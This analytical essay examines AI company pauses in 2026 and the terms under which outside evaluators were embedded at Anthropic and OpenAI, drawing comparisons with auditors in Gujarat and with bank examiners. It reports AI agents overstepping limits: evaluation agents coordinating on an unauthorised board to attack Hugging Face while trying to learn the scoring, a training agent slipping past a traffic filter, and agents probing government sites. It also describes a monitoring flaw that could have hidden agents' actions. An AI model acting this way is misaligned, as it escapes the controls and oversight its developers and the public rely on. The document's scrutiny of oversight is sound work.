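A pause can reduce risk directly by keeping a dangerous model off the market until its maker has fixed it. In the example with five companies, if one pauses for three months and cuts its own chance of causing a disaster from 2% to 0.5%, the total risk falls from 9.6% to 8.2%. The pause is worthwhile unless it makes the other companies more dangerous, for example by handing the lead to a careless one. The benefit would disappear if the risk from each of the other four rose from 2% to about 2.4%.

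This favours short pauses with a definite purpose. A three-month pause is unlikely to change who leads the industry, and the company knows what it has to fix. RAND thinks no company can make its models impossible to steal without outside help, so a pause until that is done would be open-ended. It would take the company out of the race and leave its rivals' models as dangerous as before.

A pause can also warn others. Williams and Freund think a company that stopped would send a credible signal, because stopping is expensive, and might persuade governments to act. Karnofsky expects that as long as the evidence is ambiguous, the company would seem to be raising a false alarm, and people would be less likely to listen next time. Both could be right at different times, since a pause after an obvious accident needs much less explanation than one based on a disputed biology test.

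Anthropic's old promise was both to stop for a few weeks when a specific safeguard failed and to stop for as long as necessary to meet standards it had not yet defined. The promise of a short stop was sensible, and a company could keep it. The open-ended promise was probably never binding, because keeping it could destroy the whole business. Anthropic could have dropped the open-ended promise and kept the other.

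### What OpenAI and Anthropic gave up in 2026

Karnofsky wrote in February that he didn't believe any frontier company would slow down significantly because of a policy like this. By the end of September, both OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped some of their work, mostly after the attack on Hugging Face.

METR investigated the attack and reported in August that OpenAI had been running about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in a hacking evaluation. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

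On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing to release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and earns rewards. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its report *Path to Astra*. On 1 September it classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in its framework, and two days later it began releasing the model. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI gave up a few weeks of training, and its new flagship reached customers less than eight weeks after the attack.

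The September pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet traffic and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would also pause all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. On 28 September, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

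OpenAI gave up more in September than in August, since it lost a planned launch as well as training time. But the length of the August pause is much easier to check. OpenAI said it would end the September pause once it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, so the length of that pause depends on its own judgement.

Anthropic's pauses affected training and testing more than sales. Its month-long freeze on changes to training environments came in April, two months after it dropped its promise to pause. Its 31 August post also described halting outside hacking evaluations and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks. Unlike OpenAI, which held back GPT-6.1, Anthropic didn't hold back a finished model.

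Since October, governments and the companies have said more about checking AI development than about stopping it. The EU has questioned both companies twice, and the White House Accord now has deadlines for auditors and internal controls. Amodei promised on the day of Anthropic's listing to take as long as necessary, but that is only a statement of intent.

### Leadership or reaction

A company that stops work after an accident may be showing leadership or trying to calm the public and the authorities. The order of events gives some evidence of which.

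| Step | Incident before it | Public pressure before it | Official inquiry before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic freezes changes to training environments, April | none public | little | none public |
| OpenAI pauses training, announced 18 August | attack on Hugging Face | news coverage; staff letter of 28 July | FTC inquiry, not yet public |
| Anthropic pauses riskier environments, announced 31 August | the same attack; its own three incidents | the same | the same; first EU requests, 24 August |
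| OpenAI pauses work with tools, by 25 September | escape of 20 September; probing of government sites | Coxon's resignation; Amodei's call for a slowdown | the same; Senate inquiry, early September |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1, reported 28 September | poor results in internal tests | the same | the same |

Axios reported that the FTC had begun its inquiry before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The companies may have known about the inquiry long before the public did, which makes their motives in August even harder to judge.

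Only the April freeze came before the summer's public incidents, so it is the best candidate for an example of leadership. But the evidence for it comes from Anthropic, which described the freeze in August, when it had strong reason to show that it had been careful. The freeze was also a smaller sacrifice than cancelling a launch would have been.

OpenAI's behaviour before the attack became public counts against the idea that it was leading. It kept the test going despite the warning signs in June and early July, and stopped training only after the whole industry knew what had happened. Perhaps nobody senior understood the danger until then, in which case the company lacked capacity rather than motivation.

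The decision on GPT-6.1 reflects better on OpenAI, because it was based on test results that outsiders couldn't see. A company that cared only about appearances might have released the model anyway. However, an entirely selfish company might have made the same decision as OpenAI, because customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and another escape during a Senate inquiry would have been very damaging.

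A good leader should change course when she learns that something is dangerous, but merely frightened companies also change course after a public accident. Suppose we think a company is equally likely to be careful or frightened. If 90% of careful companies and 80% of frightened ones would pause after a public accident, a pause raises the probability that this company is careful only from 50% to 53%. If 70% of careful companies but only 10% of frightened ones would pause after a near miss that nobody outside the company knows about, a pause raises that probability to 88%.

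Pauses after private near misses would therefore distinguish between the two explanations much better than anything in the table. So would a company keeping a costly safeguard after a rival released a similar model without one, or after the inquiries had ended. That last test hasn't been possible in the months since October, because officials are still asking questions and a new Congress is about to ask more. Outsiders will also rarely hear about a private near miss unless the company chooses to tell them or somebody independent can read its records.

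## Letting outside evaluators in by choice

Independent assessors can read an AI company's records only if the company or the law allows it. Since September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have both chosen to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access meant to be close to an employee's.

Verification by invitation is a check that the company could have refused, while inspection by right doesn't need the company's consent. Suppose Castlegate asks Mira, a retired engineer, to check its test machines. It lets her see the machines but not the test records. It also pays her, has its lawyers read her report before she publishes it, and can cancel her next visit if the first goes badly. A restaurant owner has none of these powers over a food inspector. The inspector chooses which fridges to open and decides when the inspection is finished, and the council pays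 her and publishes the grade.

Mira could still find an open internet connection that nobody at Castlegate had thought to look for. But a favorable report from her would reassure outsiders less than one from the food inspector, since Castlegate could have kept her away from whatever worried it. A contract can help by giving an invited evaluator more freedom over what she examines and publishes, though it can't easily stop Castlegate from inviting somebody else next year.

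### From the pledge to the first contracts

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The team would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both Anthropic's training process and its finished models. Sam Altman promised the same kind of access at OpenAI that day.

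On 18 September Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's AI business, as its first embedded evaluator, although what Faculty could see and how it would report were still undecided. Faculty was an odd choice for a test of independence, because Accenture sells its clients help with Claude and so has a reason not to embarrass Anthropic. The two companies had announced a business partnership in December 2025, under which about 30,000 Accenture staff would train to use Claude.

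At the end of the month, six companies promised outside assessments in the White House Accord, but the accord doesn't explain how to carry them out. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки* reports that more than 200 scientists and researchers signed an open letter demanding fully independent reviews, broad access to the models, and protection for evaluators against retaliation by the companies.

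Publication was the hardest point to agree on. Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". Yet two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish (The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals, and one idea under discussion was to have employees watch the evaluators work. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was asking only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

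### What Anthropic gave METR

One of the sources said that Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October. A week later, the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to METR, the non-profit Amodei had named as an example in September.

Six METR employees now have desks and computers at Anthropic and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's risk-assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague. METR researchers who work on other Anthropic projects can't see the six evaluators' work.

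Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material. This is close to what Amodei promised. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Only METR is in the top tier. Anthropic said its work with the other evaluators, including Accenture, was at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. The Accenture partnership, which looked in September like the pledge's first result, therefore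 delivered less of what Amodei promised than the arrangement with METR.

Two METR reports from 5 November show how such reviews can work, although neither came from the six embedded evaluators. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers examined internal data and interviewed staff. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was free to publish this conclusion while Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

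Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is good if AI research is already accelerating dangerously. But the redactions also mean that readers have to trust METR's judgement on the most important part of the evidence.

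Relying on outside evaluators takes a lot of trust for such a young field. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against rules that other accountants know, so her signature has a definite meaning. An AI evaluator mostly has to decide what the rules should be. Two good evaluators could read the same redacted material and disagree, and outsiders would have no way to tell which was right.

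METR has shown that it will publish unwelcome conclusions. In May METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was more favorable to the August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic invited METR back after the critical review and gave it more access, which is good evidence that the company doesn't punish evaluators for criticism, at least so far.

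### What OpenAI agreed to

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research, with a team of six, will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and check whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect such behaviour. METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will assess the quality of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

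The next table compares these agreements with the September pledge.

| | The September pledge | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI's four evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | like an employee's | like the risk teams', with three exclusions | selected models, data and staff for each project |
| Duration | ongoing | six people based in the company | four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Scope | practices, commitments, incidents and training | risks, incidents and practices | particular technical questions |
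| Publication | no editorial control | no veto; METR can contest redactions publicly | OpenAI redacts confidential material; some results stay private |

thezvi considers all four organisations good choices but finds that none of them will do the main job in the pledge, which is to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. The scope of METR's project is narrow even by its own standards. OpenAI admits in a footnote that it is "less expansive" than what METR had proposed, although METR can choose what to investigate within the run.

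Evaluators also have less contact with OpenAI's staff than employees do. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees at all, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the evaluators' teams.

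Suppose Petra, who reads test records at OpenAI, tells an Apollo researcher over lunch that a monitor was off for a week. Under the rules for Apollo, if OpenAI hasn't approved Petra as a contact, the researcher has to inform the company before they can discuss it in any depth. Apollo then can't publish what she said unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose that it declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but readers wouldn't learn that a monitor had been off.

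OpenAI replies that there are no agreed standards for embedded evaluation yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says the four are getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Some limits are also easy to defend, because an evaluator who can read everybody's messages will see customers' secrets and plans for products unrelated to safety. But Anthropic handled the same problem by excluding a few kinds of information, whereas OpenAI grants only the access needed for a narrow project.

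The agreements look better beside OpenAI's own earlier practice:

| When | Outside review | OpenAI's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | METR tests GPT-5.6 Sol | legal and communications staff have to approve the post |
| July–August 2026 | METR and Redwood Research test its system for monitoring agents | only a broad summary becomes public, and the evaluators can't disclose redactions on their own |
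| From November 2026 | Apollo assesses whether models work against their developers | it can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain what redactions did to its conclusions |

METR's note on independence (2026) gives the June terms. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the summer pilot, which involved one researcher from each organisation. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers' computers never left the building. They still found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified this.

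Evaluators have gained a real right at OpenAI since June, but Transluce still can't tell the public what it finds about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators depend on employees willing to help them. This autumn, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outside investigators.

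According to thezvi, OpenAI's ostensible reason was that the researchers had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. The researchers see the November agreements as a retreat. Mikita Balesni wrote that in his last week at the company he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all when Altman had already promised employee-like access. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wants to "quietly walk back".

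The researchers have a grievance, which is a reason for some caution about their account, but anyone can check Balesni's point by comparing the terms with the pledge. The public evidence doesn't show whether OpenAI treated the researchers fairly. A company that sincerely wanted outside evaluators could still dismiss somebody for giving them material outside the agreed limits, because it couldn't admit outsiders at all if its staff ignored the rules on secrets. But a company that wanted to withhold information from evaluators would cite the same rules.

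The remaining staff may react in much the same way in either case. Petra now knows that three colleagues who worked closely with outside investigators lost their jobs over information-sharing. She may decide not to mention the monitor, particularly if she isn't sure whether she is allowed to. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing a rule that nobody will lose their job for answering an approved evaluator's questions honestly.

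### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when a company chooses its own auditor comes from a field experiment in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) describes the experiment. The state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their air and water pollution and send the results to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its auditor.

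The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 plants for two years. They left 240 of the plants under the old system. For the other 233, chosen at random, they changed several things at once:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditors' fees came from a central pool and did not depend on the results.
- Engineers went back to some of the plants soon after the audit and measured again.
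- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system reported higher readings and were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was breaking the rules. People who worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference wasn't due to better auditors.

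The plants then cut their actual pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, a modest fall that came mostly from the worst polluters. This is the most encouraging result for AI, since the least careful companies produce so much of the total risk. But honest audits alone wouldn't have reduced pollution. The regulator in Gujarat was now getting accurate readings, and it had the power to fine a plant's owners or close the plant.

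The incentive that spoiled the old audits is easy to reproduce. Suppose Castlegate pays Mira's firm $2 million a year and would keep it for another five years if her reports are friendly. A harsh report would lose the firm $10 million of work, and if other clients replaced only half of that, honesty would cost it $5 million. If a central pool paid the firm instead, and would assign it to some company next year whatever she found, the firm would lose no money by reporting honestly.

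Accenture comes closest to the Gujarat auditors' old position, since it is a commercial company that Anthropic chose and does business with. Goodfire has a similar problem. OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its work, and thezvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire declined. Even an honest company's work can lean this way, because an engineer who hopes to be useful to a client will spend more time on faults the client wants to fix than on faults it would rather not discuss.

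METR doesn't take fees from Anthropic, so it has no fees to lose. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR accepted no payment for its November assessment, only free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. But METR still needs access, which Anthropic can withdraw. Funding evaluators through donations would solve only half of the problem that the Gujarat experiment solved, because the plants there also lost the power to choose their auditors. AI companies could pay into a shared fund and let an outside body assign their evaluators.

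The researchers in Gujarat made all four changes together, so we can't tell which mattered most. The repeat visits may have been as important as the money, and they are the hardest part to copy. Two engineers who put a probe in the same chimney should get similar numbers, but two competent teams looking for deception in a model may run different tests. A second team could at least rerun the first team's tests if the company kept the model and the records.

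### Whether there are enough evaluators

Independent evaluators also need time. METR's November assessment took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for about eleven weeks, and included some fifteen interviews. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site, after OpenAI had first offered two. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

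Six evaluators at a company of more than 5,000 people would need about two years to read the 140,000 test runs that Anthropic searched in July, at ten minutes each. If they read a random 5,000 instead, and each of the three accidental intrusions had left its traces in a single run, they would have about a 10% chance of finding at least one. Anthropic found all three within two days because it already suspected what to look for. Evaluators may therefore contribute most by suggesting things to look for that the company hasn't thought of, which depends more on experience and talking freely with staff than on hours of reading.

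In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He would judge the arrangement by whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable.

METR depends on donors to grow, and they give far less than the companies earn. In 2024 it received about $17 million through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic fund. Anthropic now takes in that much in less than two and a half hours. METR also competes for staff with Anthropic and OpenAI, which can offer shares. Because METR now works at both companies, they would lose their most experienced outside evaluator at the same time if it lost its donors or its reputation.

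### Supervisors inside banks

Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent for embedded evaluators. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises many of the largest American banks, keeps teams of examiners in those banks' offices all year. The examiners read internal reports, sit in on meetings and question the staff, as the METR team is supposed to do.

But examiners have more power than METR. A bank can't choose its examiners, limit what they read or ask them to leave. It pays for them through fees that the agency collects from every bank and sets based on each bank's size, so examiners don't earn less for being harsh. If an examiner finds a bank taking reckless risks, the agency can order the bank to stop. Anthropic concedes that the comparison is imperfect.

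The right to publish gives METR one advantage over bank examiners. Bank examination results are confidential by law, but examiners don't need publicity because their agency can act on a finding in private. Invited evaluators have no such power, so nearly all their influence comes from what they can tell the public. A redaction that would hardly matter in a bank examination can therefore remove most of the value of an AI evaluation. Redactions would matter less if evaluators could show the unredacted report to an official able to act on it.

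Even examiners with full legal powers miss things, or see them and fail to act. The Comptroller's office had about 60 examiners at Wells Fargo while the bank's staff opened millions of accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The office admitted in 2017 that it had missed early warnings. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, three times the average for similar banks, when it collapsed in March 2023. Ten times as many evaluators at Anthropic might still miss the next serious fault, and a right to issue orders would help only if somebody used it in time.

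Amodei seems to agree that invitations aren't enough, since his November essay lists embedded evaluators among the things a federal law should require. Until such a law passes, a lawsuit may reveal more than an evaluator can. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If the case proceeds, the state can ask a court to order OpenAI to hand over documents and its staff to testify, whether or not they are on a list of approved contacts.

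### How much of the pledge reached OpenAI

Altman replied the day Amodei's essay came out, which looks like the race to the top at its fastest. Nine weeks later, OpenAI had signed contracts with four credible organisations, although no law required it to. Some of this would probably have happened anyway. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had set out OpenAI's approach to outside testing a year earlier, and the company's summer pilot with METR and Redwood ended a month before Amodei's pledge. OpenAI's November announcement linked the agreements to the White House Accord and, as thezvi noticed, didn't mention Altman's promise.

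Anthropic's example probably influenced the discussion most. Without it, OpenAI's pilots would have looked generous. It gave critics a standard to hold OpenAI to, "employee-like access," and Anthropic's agreement with METR made it hard to argue that such access was impractical.

The promise itself spread most easily. Some of the practice followed, namely access to unreleased models and training records and a limited right to discuss redactions. OpenAI does not yet have a broad, continuing check on whether it keeps its word, which would do the most to expose a safety practice that exists in name only. On the evidence so far, OpenAI has mostly adopted a diluted version of the practice, though this is still an improvement on its low starting point in June.

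A weak form of outside evaluation can also be a step toward a stronger one, as self-assessment was in the chemical industry before certification. OpenAI calls its agreements a first phase, and after their six-week project, it and Transluce plan another of about eight weeks in early 2027. Transluce would then see more models and learn how test results affect decisions to release them. It would still have far less access than an employee, but it would be closer to the decisions that a safety promise is supposed to govern.
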